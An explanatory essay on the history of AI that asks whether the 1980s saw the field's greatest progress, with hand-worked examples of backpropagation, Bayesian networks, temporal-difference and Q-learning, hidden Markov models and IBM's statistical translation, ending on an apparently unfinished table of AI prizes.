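# The pace of AI progress by decade, and whether the 1980s saw the most

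## What counts as progress, and the claim about the 1980s

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or following a conversation. The field is about seventy years old and has advanced unevenly. Years of excitement and generous funding have given way to years with little of either, and people who have spent their careers in the field disagree about when the real advances came. One view is that researchers in the 1980s had the decisive ideas, and that later researchers mostly ran them on faster computers with more data.

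Whether the 1980s saw the most progress in AI depends on what counts as progress. People have counted new methods, stronger chess programs, bigger budgets and paying customers as progress, and these came at different times.

### The usual chronology

Most histories of AI begin in the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, a young Dartmouth College professor who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", gathered researchers there for about eight weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces two rival camps back to that meeting. One camp worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by logic or search. Given the facts that a robin is a bird and that birds lay eggs, a symbolic program might work out that robins lay eggs. The other camp built neural networks, programs of many simple connected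 units that learn from examples. Their builders adjust the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the answers improve, rather than writing rules. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine of the late 1950s, had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 artificial neurons, which together produced a single output.

Symbolic AI dominated the early decades, and expectations were high. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. When results fell short, governments cut their funding. Writers use the term AI winter for a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI. The term doesn't imply that research itself slowed, and whether it did during the first winter, in the 1970s, is disputed. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the term first appeared in 1984 as the topic of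 a debate at the field's annual American meeting, where Minsky and Roger Schank warned the business community that enthusiasm had again got out of hand.

Enthusiasm in the 1980s centred on expert systems, which apply if-then rules, gathered from specialists and written by hand, to a narrow problem in a field such as medicine or law. Investors hoped for quick commercial uses. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, went further and tried to write down common sense. By 2017 his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, but IEEE Spectrum judged it still nowhere near general intelligence. The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s, partly because they needed specialised hardware and cheap desktop computers were catching up. A second AI winter followed, and by the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks was fashionable in universities.

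Research continued through that winter with statistical methods, which estimate from data how probable each possible answer is. These methods spread through the field in the 1990s and early 2000s. They were a break from the approaches that led the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, which owed nothing to statistics or probability, according to a column on the history of AI in Communications of the ACM. But the standard periods overlap at the edges. The next column in the series, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, dates the start of the data-heavy style to the 1980s, with hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence, such as the sounds of speech, as evidence of hidden states that follow one another with certain probabilities.

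Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came next. In 2012 a network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and the next year almost every entrant used neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, a network design that is easier to train on many processors at once. The transformer made large language models possible. These are networks trained on vast amounts of text to choose a plausible next word. OpenAI released the best known of them, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022.

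This chronology mostly records which approach was in favour and who funded it, and it lists the 1980s as the decade of expert systems. But people who consider the 1980s the great decade of AI usually have neural networks in mind, which most of the field at the time thought were a dead end.

### The claim and its nearest statement in print

People more often assume that AI advanced most in the 1980s, or mention it in passing, than argue for it, and there seems to be no standard study behind the claim. The closest thing to a full statement is James Somers's article for MIT Technology Review, *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). Somers, a writer and programmer, visited Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto at the height of the excitement over deep learning and was struck by how old its central idea was. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had published a paper on backpropagation, a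 method that works out, layer by layer, how each weight of a network should change to reduce its error. Somers summarized the field by saying that AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backpropagation. He wrote that it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to fulfill the discovery's promise. He described the latest work as closer to engineering, even tinkering, than to science, and wondered whether the field was at the end of a revolution, though everyone around him thought it was at the beginning.

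Jeff Dean of Google, a researcher on the winning side, tells a similar story in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022). He recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks in parallel. He was already convinced that the networks were the right abstraction and lacked only computing power, and he thought that using 64 processors instead of one might provide enough. They turned out to need about a million times more computing power. Computers that powerful began to appear around 2008, and the revival of neural networks began with them.

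Somers traced AI's later success to one idea published in the 1980s, but he did not say that decade was AI's best. Dean, as his title suggests, prefers a different decade. To rank the decades, one has to decide what counts as progress, and there are at least three candidates.

### Three readings

The claim that the 1980s saw the most progress can mean that the decade produced more foundational ideas than any other, where a foundational idea is a technique or result that many later systems depend on. This is the ideas reading. Testing it requires a dated list of such ideas, compiled by a rule fixed before counting. The reading is well supported if the 1980s lead under several reasonable rules, but not if another decade takes the lead whenever the rule changes slightly.

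The leading decade could well change, because the dates are in dispute. Somers gives 1986 for the breakthrough in backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, credits the algorithm to Seppo Linnainmaa's work of 1970, and finds working methods for training networks with many layers in a 1965 publication by Ivakhnenko and Lapa. Somers and Schmidhuber disagree partly because they are dating different things. Somers dates the demonstration that made people take the method seriously for neural networks, while Schmidhuber dates the first appearance of the mathematics. Both dates are defensible, but using Schmidhuber's instead of Somers's moves the most important entry on the list from the 1980s to the 1970s.

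Such a count also suffers from recognition lag, the years between an idea's publication and its general acceptance as important. By Somers's account, the lag for backpropagation was a quarter of a century. In 1985, people would probably have filled the list with expert systems, and a list made today will miss recent work whose importance is recognized only later. The count may therefore underrate the most recent decades relative to the 1980s, which are old enough for most of their important ideas to have been recognized.

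A different claim, the speed reading, is that AI capability improved more in the 1980s than in any later ten-year period. The economist Robin Hanson's remark that progress slowed after 1988 lends it some support. To confirm it, we would want scores on the same tasks, under the same rules, from the 1970s onward, showing the fastest improvement in the 1980s. Faster improvement in a later period would refute it.

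Most testimony is against the claim that AI improved fastest in the 1980s. Communications of the ACM describes the expert-system industry as a brief success in a long record of disappointment, in which techniques that impressed on toy problems in the lab failed on full-sized ones. Dean makes the same complaint about the period's neural networks, which did well on toy problems but did nothing interesting on real ones. Such testimony is weaker evidence than measurements over time, and expert systems had real users whose experience should count. But anyone defending the claim has to explain why so few people at the time noticed machines improving quickly outside the lab.

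Somers made a third claim, which might be called the inheritance reading, that the gains since the 1980s came mainly from applying ideas of the 1980s with more computing power and more data. The relevant quantities are training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that gives the same performance with less compute or data. The cleanest test would be to run the methods of 1989, unchanged, on present-day machines with present-day data. If they come close to current systems, the inheritance reading is right, but if they fall well short, the work done since then was more than application.

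There are reasons to expect them to stall, or at least to fall well short. A post by the teaching group fast.ai, *It used to be called big data* (2016), lists what a student of neural networks from the 1980s would find changed. The list includes larger datasets, with a warning that people often overstate their importance, and graphics processors, which made training faster by orders of magnitude. But it also includes changes in method. Networks now have several hidden layers (layers between input and output) where they used to have one. A single hidden layer is enough in theory, but it can need exponentially more units to do the same job. Other technical improvements made training faster and more reliable. One of these is dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The transformer, which came out a year after the post,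 belongs on the list too.

Schmidhuber's more pointed objection is that in the 1980s, backpropagation worked for shallow networks but failed for deep ones. He credits his student Sepp Hochreiter with showing why in 1991. As the error signal passes back through many layers, it tends to either shrink toward zero or grow out of bounds, and in both cases learning fails. This seems to contradict Somers, who says Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train a deep network. But much of the conflict is about the word "deep". Somers means more than two or three layers, while Schmidhuber calls anything under about ten computational stages shallow and wanted to train networks with a thousand. They can both be right. If they are, later researchers still had to work out how to train much deeper networks after 1986, and deep learning owes less to the 1986 result than "deep learning is backprop"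 suggests.

Somers showed that modern systems depend on backpropagation, and the large language models that followed his article learn by it too. (The plateau he thought possible did not arrive.) But a system can depend on an old idea without owing most of its performance to it. If dependence were enough to assign credit, the credit would pass back beyond 1986 to Linnainmaa in 1970, then to the perceptron, and eventually to calculus. The inheritance reading needs the stronger claim that most of the performance comes from the old idea, and that share is hard to measure because methods and compute interact. A technique can be useless on a small computer and valuable on a large one, so how much credit goes to the technique and how much to the larger computer depends on which we imagine adding first.

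One of the three readings can be true while another is false, though they are easy to confuse. If the inheritance reading is true almost entirely because of backpropagation, the 1980s might still have produced fewer foundational ideas than the 1950s or the 1990s. Suppose instead that the 1980s did produce the most ideas. Most of them could have gone unused for years, as backpropagation did, while machines improved slowly, so the speed reading would be false. Expert systems could also have made the 1980s a decade of fast practical gains without contributing to later AI, which would support the speed reading but not the inheritance reading.

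The inheritance and speed readings conflict. If later researchers got the benefits of work done in the 1980s, then those benefits came after the 1980s. Anyone who cites Somers to show that AI was improving fastest in the 1980s has his argument backwards, because he says that backpropagation was attractive mathematics that accomplished very little for decades.

### Other people's favourite years

Other decades also have a claim to the most progress. According to the transcript in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Minsky told an MIT panel titled "The Golden Age" on 3 May 2011 that there had been "a lot of progress in robotics in the 1960s and '70s", but that something then went wrong. He wanted a return to the old days. But he was complaining about robotics, where he thought students were building machines that danced or played soccer and neglecting to make them smarter, so his remarks don't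 clearly apply to AI as a whole.

Schmidhuber argues for twelve months in 1990 and 1991, when his group in Munich published what he describes as early forms of several techniques now in daily use, including a relative of the transformer and a way of training one network to imitate another. Dean calls the years from about 2011 a golden decade, in which machines became able to see, hear and handle language in ways the field's founders had hoped for.

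Each of the three chose years when he was hard at work himself. Any of them may still be right, and Schmidhuber in particular supplies dates and publications that others can check. But a tally of such preferences would reflect when people did their own work more than how much progress each decade saw. The criteria also differ, since Schmidhuber goes by when an idea first appeared and Dean by when machines could do things.

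Patrick Winston, who spoke on the same panel as Minsky and directed MIT's AI laboratory for most of its existence, thought the field had made less progress over the previous twenty years than it should have, and said that "what went wrong went wrong in the '80s". He gave three reasons. AI turned out to be useful, which drew researchers into business. The end of the Cold War made sponsors less patient. Worst of all, in his view, the field split into communities devoted to particular mechanisms, with separate conferences for neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, and their members picked problems to suit the mechanism. But the separate conferences could also be evidence of how much research was going on.

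### Five things to count

Disagreements of this kind are easier to handle once it is clear what each side is counting. For AI there are five main possibilities.

One kind of evidence is ideas, taken from dated lists of techniques and discoveries or from work that later won prizes. This evidence is directly relevant if progress means new ideas, but ideas are hard to date and recognition can lag behind the work.

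Another measure of progress is performance, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems. Chess has the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. If the claim about the 1980s is read as a claim about speed, it concerns performance. But benchmarks are short-lived. Many ImageNet entrants had error rates down to 5 percent by 2017, and the organisers then ended the contest, so its record covers only a few years of one task. Rankings of periods can also depend on how gains are calculated, since a fall in errors from 15 percent to 5 is both a gain of ten percentage points and the removal of two thirds of the mistakes.

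Resources, meaning money, people, papers and computing power, are the easiest to document. IEEE Spectrum cites an analysis by OpenAI in which the compute used for the largest systems doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Dean notes that researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine-learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009. These are inputs, and a field can use a lot of them without making much progress. The surge in compute doesn't settle the inheritance reading either, because companies would buy more compute whether old methods needed it or new methods had made it worth having.

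Use means systems doing work for people outside the laboratory. American banks adopted neural networks developed at Bell Laboratories to process checks, and by 2017, Schmidhuber reports, a type of network that his group published in 1997 was handling over 30 billion translations a week at Facebook. Dating such advances by when they were adopted, rather than when they were invented, gives more of the credit to recent decades.

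Last, we can ask experts how far the field has come, or how long they think it will take to reach human-level AI, meaning AI that does the tasks in question about as well as people, though the exact definition varies by survey. Experts can weigh things that no count captures, but they can also draw opposite conclusions about the same years. MIT News' *Of minds and machines* reported that at the 2011 symposium where Winston traced the trouble to the 1980s, his MIT colleague Tomaso Poggio said interest in AI returns in waves about every 25 years, and dated one of them, the rise of machine learning and neural networks, to around 1985.

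## The techniques published in the 1980s and how they work

The case for the 1980s as AI's best decade rests mainly on methods that researchers still use. They came out of the rise of machine learning and neural networks, which Poggio dated to around 1985. The strongest examples are backpropagation, Bayesian networks, learning from successive predictions, and the statistical models that IBM built for speech and translation. The core idea of each is simple enough to work through by hand on a small example.

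### Backpropagation

A neural network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs is easy to train. When an output is too low, the training program raises the weights from the inputs that were active, and it lowers them when the output is too high. But such a network can recognise only a limited range of patterns, as Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book. Adding a hidden layer removes this limit but makes training harder, because the training examples specify what the outputs should be but not what the hidden units should do. When an output is wrong, it isn't obvious how much each hidden unit contributed to the mistake.

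Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, solved this with two passes through the network. In the forward pass, each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds them up, and sends the result to the next layer. In the backward pass, the program starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. This gives the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases.

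Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two weights of 0.5. The input is 1 and the target is 1. The hidden unit's value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rumelhart and his co-authors defined the error as half the squared difference between output and target, which here is ½ × (0.25 − 1)² = 0.281. The backward pass then goes as follows:

- Gradient at the output: 0.25 − 1 = −0.75
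- Gradient for the second weight: −0.75 × 0.5 (the hidden unit's value) = −0.375
- Gradient at the hidden unit: −0.75 × 0.5 (the second weight) = −0.375
- Gradient for the first weight: −0.375 × 1 (the input) = −0.375

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The program multiplies each gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.5375, the new output is 0.5375 × 0.5375, or about 0.289, and the error falls to 0.253. A step size of 3 would raise the output to 2.64, further from the target than the original output, which is why training takes many small steps.

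In a larger network, a hidden unit feeds several others, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions passed back from all of them. One backward pass therefore computes the gradients for every weight, using about as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the error would need a separate forward pass for every weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of them.

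The worked example leaves out the non-linear function that real networks need at each hidden unit. Its two weights could be replaced by a single weight of 0.25, and any network that only multiplies and sums is likewise equivalent to a one-layer network, however many layers it has. Rumelhart and colleagues put each unit's total through an S-shaped curve that squashes it to between 0 and 1. The backward pass then also multiplies by the slope of the curve, which is never more than a quarter. Repeated over many layers, this multiplication is one source of the vanishing error signal that Hochreiter analysed in 1991.

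"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) describes a network that had to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. No single input is evidence either way, so a network without hidden units can't do it. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network found a solution with two hidden units. The weights into each hidden unit were equal and opposite about the middle of the row, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. Their sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel. The network had trained on all 64 patterns, so the demonstration tested whether it could represent the rule, not how it handled new cases.

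The other demonstration did include new cases, though only four. It used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, from which the researchers drew 104 facts, such as who is whose aunt. They trained a network of roughly 600 weights on 100 of them, and it got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. Yet one hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Researchers had usually had to design such features themselves. Present-day language models also learn to represent words as patterns of activity by making predictions, on a far larger scale.

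Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that backpropagation might settle on weights that were far from the best but that no small change could improve. In their experience this rarely happened, and adding a few connections usually fixed it. They offered no proof, and researchers who train very large networks still rely largely on that kind of experience.

### Bayesian networks

Symbolic AI used logic in which a statement is either true or false, but doctors and mechanics have to reason about things that are only likely. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, though the rules for calculating it were arbitrary, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Probability theory had better rules but seemed impractical, because a complete description of twenty yes-or-no variables needs a probability for every combination of their values, which is more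 than a million numbers.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to reduce the number of probabilities needed, which he described in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a point in a diagram, with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. If none of the twenty variables has more than two direct causes, eighty numbers are enough, and multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any combination of values.

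Suppose that on any morning a car has a 10 percent chance of a dead battery and, independently, a 10 percent chance of an empty tank. It starts unless the battery is dead or the tank is empty. The chance that both are fine is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the car fails to start 19 percent of the time. When it fails, the probability that the battery is dead is 0.10 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 percent. Then the driver discovers that the tank is empty. The car would have failed to start with any battery, so the empty tank explains away the failure as evidence about the battery, and the probability of a dead one falls back to 10 percent.

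People reason this way without noticing, but the reasoning is awkward to write as rules. A rule such as "if the car does not start, suspect the battery" needs an exception for the empty tank, and another for every other possible cause. In a Bayesian network, the change in belief follows from the probability calculation, and someone can add a third cause without rewriting the rest of the network.

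Pearl also showed how to do the calculation by passing numbers between neighbouring variables. The method gives exact answers when there is only one route between any two variables in the diagram. With many interlocking routes, exact calculation can take too long to be practical, so people use approximations. In the late 1980s a Danish group built such a network to interpret electrical recordings from muscles, and medical diagnosis became the usual area for testing the method.

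Within a few years, Bayesian networks changed how AI researchers thought. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, compared Pearl's contribution to probability models with what George Boole did for logic. Communications of the ACM reports his view that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps soon adopted a probabilistic approach. Engineers now use Bayesian networks to diagnose faults and assess risks, and a form of Pearl's calculation decodes error-correcting codes in mobile phones. The systems that get most of the attention today, such as chatbots, draw on them much less. Their weights don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge. Pearl, who has dismissed current methods as curve fitting, wanted models in which human experts had defined the relationships, so that a program could show the reasons for a conclusion.

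### Learning from successive predictions

Backpropagation needs a target to compare each output with, and in many tasks the target comes late. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before knowing who has won, and the result doesn't show which moves were good. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) proposed learning from the change between one prediction and the next instead of waiting for the outcome.

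His example was a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday she puts the chance at 50 percent, and on Tuesday, with more information, at 75 percent. Conventional learning waits until Saturday and then moves the prediction for days like Monday toward what happened. Temporal-difference learning, as Sutton called it, makes the correction on Tuesday. In its simplest form, where the program stores a separate prediction P for each kind of day, the rule is:

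new Pₜ = Pₜ + α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)

Here Pₜ is today's prediction, Pₜ₊₁ is tomorrow's, and α is a step size. With α = 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.525. The conventional method would raise it to 0.55 if Saturday was wet, or lower it to 0.45 if Saturday was dry. The new rule needs less memory because the program doesn't have to store the whole week's predictions until Saturday.

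Temporal-difference learning adjusts a prediction using a later prediction instead of the final outcome. Sutton used a board game to explain why this can work better. In his example, a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that she knows loses nine times out of ten, but she wins by luck. The conventional method learns from the win and rates the unfamiliar position as winning. Temporal-difference learning rates it as bad because it led to a bad position, and this is usually correct. The rating can be wrong if the second position loses except when reached from the first, because the method ignores how the player got there.

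Sutton tested the idea on a simple random-walk problem. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row. The program has to estimate, from each position, the chance that the marker leaves on the right. The correct answers run from 1/6 to 5/6. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the programs went over each set repeatedly, every version of temporal-difference learning beat the conventional method, which fits the training walks as closely as possible but predicts new ones less well. He also varied how far back each correction reached, using a parameter λ. If λ is 0.5, the prediction one step earlier gets half the correction and the one before that gets a quarter. When the programs went through the data only once, the best value of λ was around 0.3.

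Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned in a similar way in the 1950s, as Sutton acknowledged. But researchers had always used the method as part of a larger program, and nobody had proved that it led to correct predictions. Sutton proved that the simplest version led to correct predictions on average, for predictions that are weighted sums of the inputs and for sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. The proof does not cover multilayer networks.

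Predicting how well things will go is not the same as deciding what to do. A program that can only evaluate positions needs to know where each action leads before it can choose one. Chris Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, removed this requirement in his 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. His method, Q-learning, keeps a value Q for each action in each situation and updates it like this:

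new Q = Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − Q)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose an action has a value of 2, taking it earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the update moves the value a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35. The rule uses the value of the best next action even if the program tries a different one, so the program can experiment freely and still learn what each action is worth when the best actions follow it.

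This line of work had its early success in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had written a program called Neurogammon, which learned by backpropagation from records of expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. For its successor, TD-Gammon, he used Sutton's method to train a network that played against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the network started with random weights, so its first moves were random, and early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where people usually take 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units that was given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon.

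Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the expert features he had designed for Neurogammon, and it played much better than Neurogammon had. In late 1991 it lost only 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. For thirty years nearly all experts had played the opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 the same way, but nearly all switched after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move.

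The dice in backgammon create several hundred possible continuations per turn, so deep search doesn't work well. A program needs to judge positions well instead, as TD-Gammon did. But Tesauro thought the dice had also helped it learn, because they led to a wide variety of positions and meant that even random games ended. He expected chess and Go to be harder, and wrote that learning from rewards had so far produced few practical successes on large problems.

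In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, combined Q-learning with a deep network that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image. PPO, a training method that companies have used to adjust chatbots according to people's ratings of their answers, also uses Sutton's idea. According to *td learning*, a researcher's notes on Sutton's paper, PPO uses temporal differences to estimate how much better an action was than expected.

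### Statistical models of speech and translation

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used word counts to avoid having to write rules for English. With enough text, a program can estimate which words tend to follow which. Linguists used pairs of sentences such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" to show how hard the rules are to write. Parsing these sentences correctly seemed to require knowing that there are fruit flies but no time flies, whereas a program can estimate word sequences without that knowledge. Jelinek suggested that his speech recogniser worked better with fewer linguists involved.

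The group's main tool was the hidden Markov model. For example, a word might consist of a hiss followed by a vowel. The recogniser has to infer these two states from a series of short sound measurements, simplified here to "quiet" and "loud". The word begins with the hiss, and at each step the speaker stays on it with probability 0.6 or moves to the vowel with probability 0.4. The hiss is quiet 80 percent of the time and loud 20 percent, while the vowel is loud 70 percent of the time. If the measurements are quiet, then loud, the probability of staying on the hiss and producing these sounds is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096, and the probability of moving to the vowel and producing them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224. The speaker is therefore more than twice as likely to have moved to the vowel, and the model gives the sounds a total probability of 0.32. The recogniser repeats this calculation with a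 model of every other word and favours the words that make the sounds most probable, taking into account which words usually follow the previous ones. The model can handle slow speech because the speaker can stay in a state for any number of steps.

The mathematics of hidden Markov models dates from the late 1960s, and researchers at IBM and elsewhere were applying it to speech in the 1970s, so the 1980s contributed more to the method's results than to the idea behind it. Lawrence Rabiner of Bell Laboratories published a tutorial in 1989 that taught the method to a generation of engineers. In his recollection, ETHW's *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people came to use it daily over the telephone. Neural networks have since replaced it in most speech recognisers, but biologists still use it to find genes and compare proteins.

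IBM's researchers then tried the same approach on translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) presented it in *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* at COLING, the main conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer had written that "the crude force of computers is not science," according to a talk by Jelinek quoted in the blog post *crude force of computers is not science* (2010). The reviewer added that linguists had known since 1950 that the statistical approach, which Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949, was a mistake. The IBM group thought Weaver had lacked only text and computing power, and estimated that computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950.

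Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, gave results. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence with the highest value of:

Pr(English) × Pr(French | English)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that someone would write the English sentence. The second, the translation model, is the probability that a translator given that sentence would produce the French one. By Bayes' theorem, the English sentence with the highest product of the two is the most probable original. The translation model only has to suggest the right words, because the language model can put them in order. To test how well a language model could do this, the group cut 38 short English sentences into separate words and had a program reassemble them. It restored 24 of the sentences exactly.

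The translation model had to learn from pairs of translated sentences in which nobody had matched up the individual words. In a simplified version of the method, suppose there are only two examples, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program starts by treating every pairing as equally likely, so it splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in that example. Across both examples, "the" gets a total credit of 1 for "la" and 0.5 each for "maison" and "fleur". The estimated probability that "the" produces "la" is therefore 1 ÷ 2 = 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for each of the other two. When the program repeats the procedure with these estimates, "house" gets more of the credit for "maison", because "the" is now less likely to produce it, and the figure for "la" rises to 60 percent. After enough rounds, the program has matched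 each English word with its French translation.

The full model also estimated how many French words each English word produces and how far words move in translation. IBM obtained about three million pairs of sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both languages. From 40,000 of these pairs, the program learned that "not" usually becomes two French words, "ne" and "pas". It also matched "hear" with "bravo", because English-speaking members shouted "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shouted "Bravo!"

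In the translation test, Brown and colleagues limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and gave the program 73 new sentences. It matched the official translation in 5 percent of cases and was acceptable in 48 percent, while 37 percent of its output was ungrammatical. Correcting the results would have taken about 60 percent fewer keystrokes than typing translations from scratch. This was impressive for a first attempt with almost no linguistics, and the researchers had used about 1 percent of their data for the translation model. But the older rule-based approach still had the better products. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, thought that IBM had done better than many sceptics expected, but that its purely statistical system had not equalled SYSTRAN, a long-established commercial program.

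Google ran its translation service on statistical methods of this kind from 2006 until it began switching to neural networks in 2016. The language model has outlasted the rest of the method. The IBM group computed the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it, as large language models do. In its translation tests, the IBM program used only the one preceding word, whereas current models can use a book's length of preceding text.

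### Other networks and a theory of learning

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works as a memory. Every pair of units has a connection, equally strong in both directions, and each unit repeatedly switches on or off according to the weighted sum of the others. Hopfield defined a quantity, analogous to energy in physics, that can only fall as units switch one at a time, so the network always settles. The weights can be chosen so that it settles into patterns stored in advance. Given part of a pattern, the network fills in the rest. It can store only about 14 random patterns for every 100 units.

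The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985, added hidden units and randomness. Its units switch on with a probability that depends on the energy, which lets the network escape poor settling points. The training rule compares how often two units are on together when the network is given real data with how often they are when it runs freely. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the rule raises the weight between them. The rule is simple and needs no backward pass, but the network must settle many times for each small change in the weights, and backpropagation soon proved much faster.

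Convolutional networks use the same feature detectors across a whole picture, because an object looks the same wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers of units that detected the same small features at every position with layers that tolerated small shifts. He trained it without backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network with shared detectors on handwritten digits from American postal codes. A detector covering a patch of five by five pixels needs 25 weights for the whole picture, instead of 25 new weights at each position. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable parameters, and it misclassified about 5 percent of new digits. Image recognition relied on such networks for most of the 2010s, and they remain common.

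Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) defined what it would mean to prove that a machine can learn something. The machine must be likely to find a rule that is approximately correct, from a reasonable number of examples and in a reasonable amount of time. In the simplest case, suppose a program chooses among a million possible rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples it has seen. Then 369 random examples are enough to be 99 percent sure that the chosen rule will be wrong in at most 5 percent of new cases. Valiant founded a branch of computer science with this definition. But this kind of calculation gives no useful guarantee for large neural networks, because they have so many possible settings that it greatly overestimates how many examples they need.

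### What the systems could not yet do

Few of these demonstrations could have been useful to anyone outside research, partly because computers were too slow. By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but according to Communications of the ACM, a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, which made the system hard to show to visitors. Text was also scarce. One of IBM's best sources of English was a collection of 100 million words of legal documents that the company had put into machine-readable form while defending itself against antitrust charges. Few university groups could have assembled anything like it.

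Each program also did one narrow task. LeCun's network read single digits that other software had already found on the envelope and scaled to a standard size. Tesauro's network could only evaluate backgammon positions. No network of the 1980s could describe an ordinary photograph, and no statistical program could hold a conversation.

Most of these techniques came into wide use after the 1980s. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream parsing research by about 1992. Dictation software for continuous speech became usable on home computers by the end of the 1990s. Russell and Peter Norvig gave neural networks one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 textbook.

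Speech recognition improved quickly in this period. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a survey from the mid-1990s, reports that the word error rate had fallen by more than a factor of five in a decade, and that ordinary workstations could recognise continuous speech from any speaker in real time. Of the techniques covered here, speech recognition provides the best evidence that AI progressed fastest in the 1980s, though part of that decade of improvement falls in the 1990s, and the survey attributes the faster recognition to faster computers as well as better search methods.

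## Counting discoveries and prizes by decade

Researchers still use several methods from the 1980s, but they also use methods from other decades. If we measure progress by ideas, the 1980s saw the most only if they produced more of these methods than any other decade. Testing that requires a count across the field's whole history. Prizes are a convenient place to start because committees have already chosen the entries.

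### Prizes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has given the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, since 1966. Seven of the awards were for work in AI. The table gives the date of the work each of these awards honoured, and also includes the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

| Prize | Winners | Work honoured | Date of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1969 | Minsky | Founding research in AI | 1950s and 1960s |
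| Turing 1971 | McCarthy | Founding research, the LISP programming language | From the mid-1950s |
| Turing 1975 | Allen Newell, Herbert Simon | Programs that prove theorems and solve problems | From the mid-1950s |
| Turing 1994 | Edward Feigenbaum, Raj Reddy | Large AI systems | From the mid-1960s |
| Turing 2011 | Pearl | Bayesian networks | 1982–1988 |
| Turing 2018 | Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, LeCun | Deep learning | Mostly from 1983 on |
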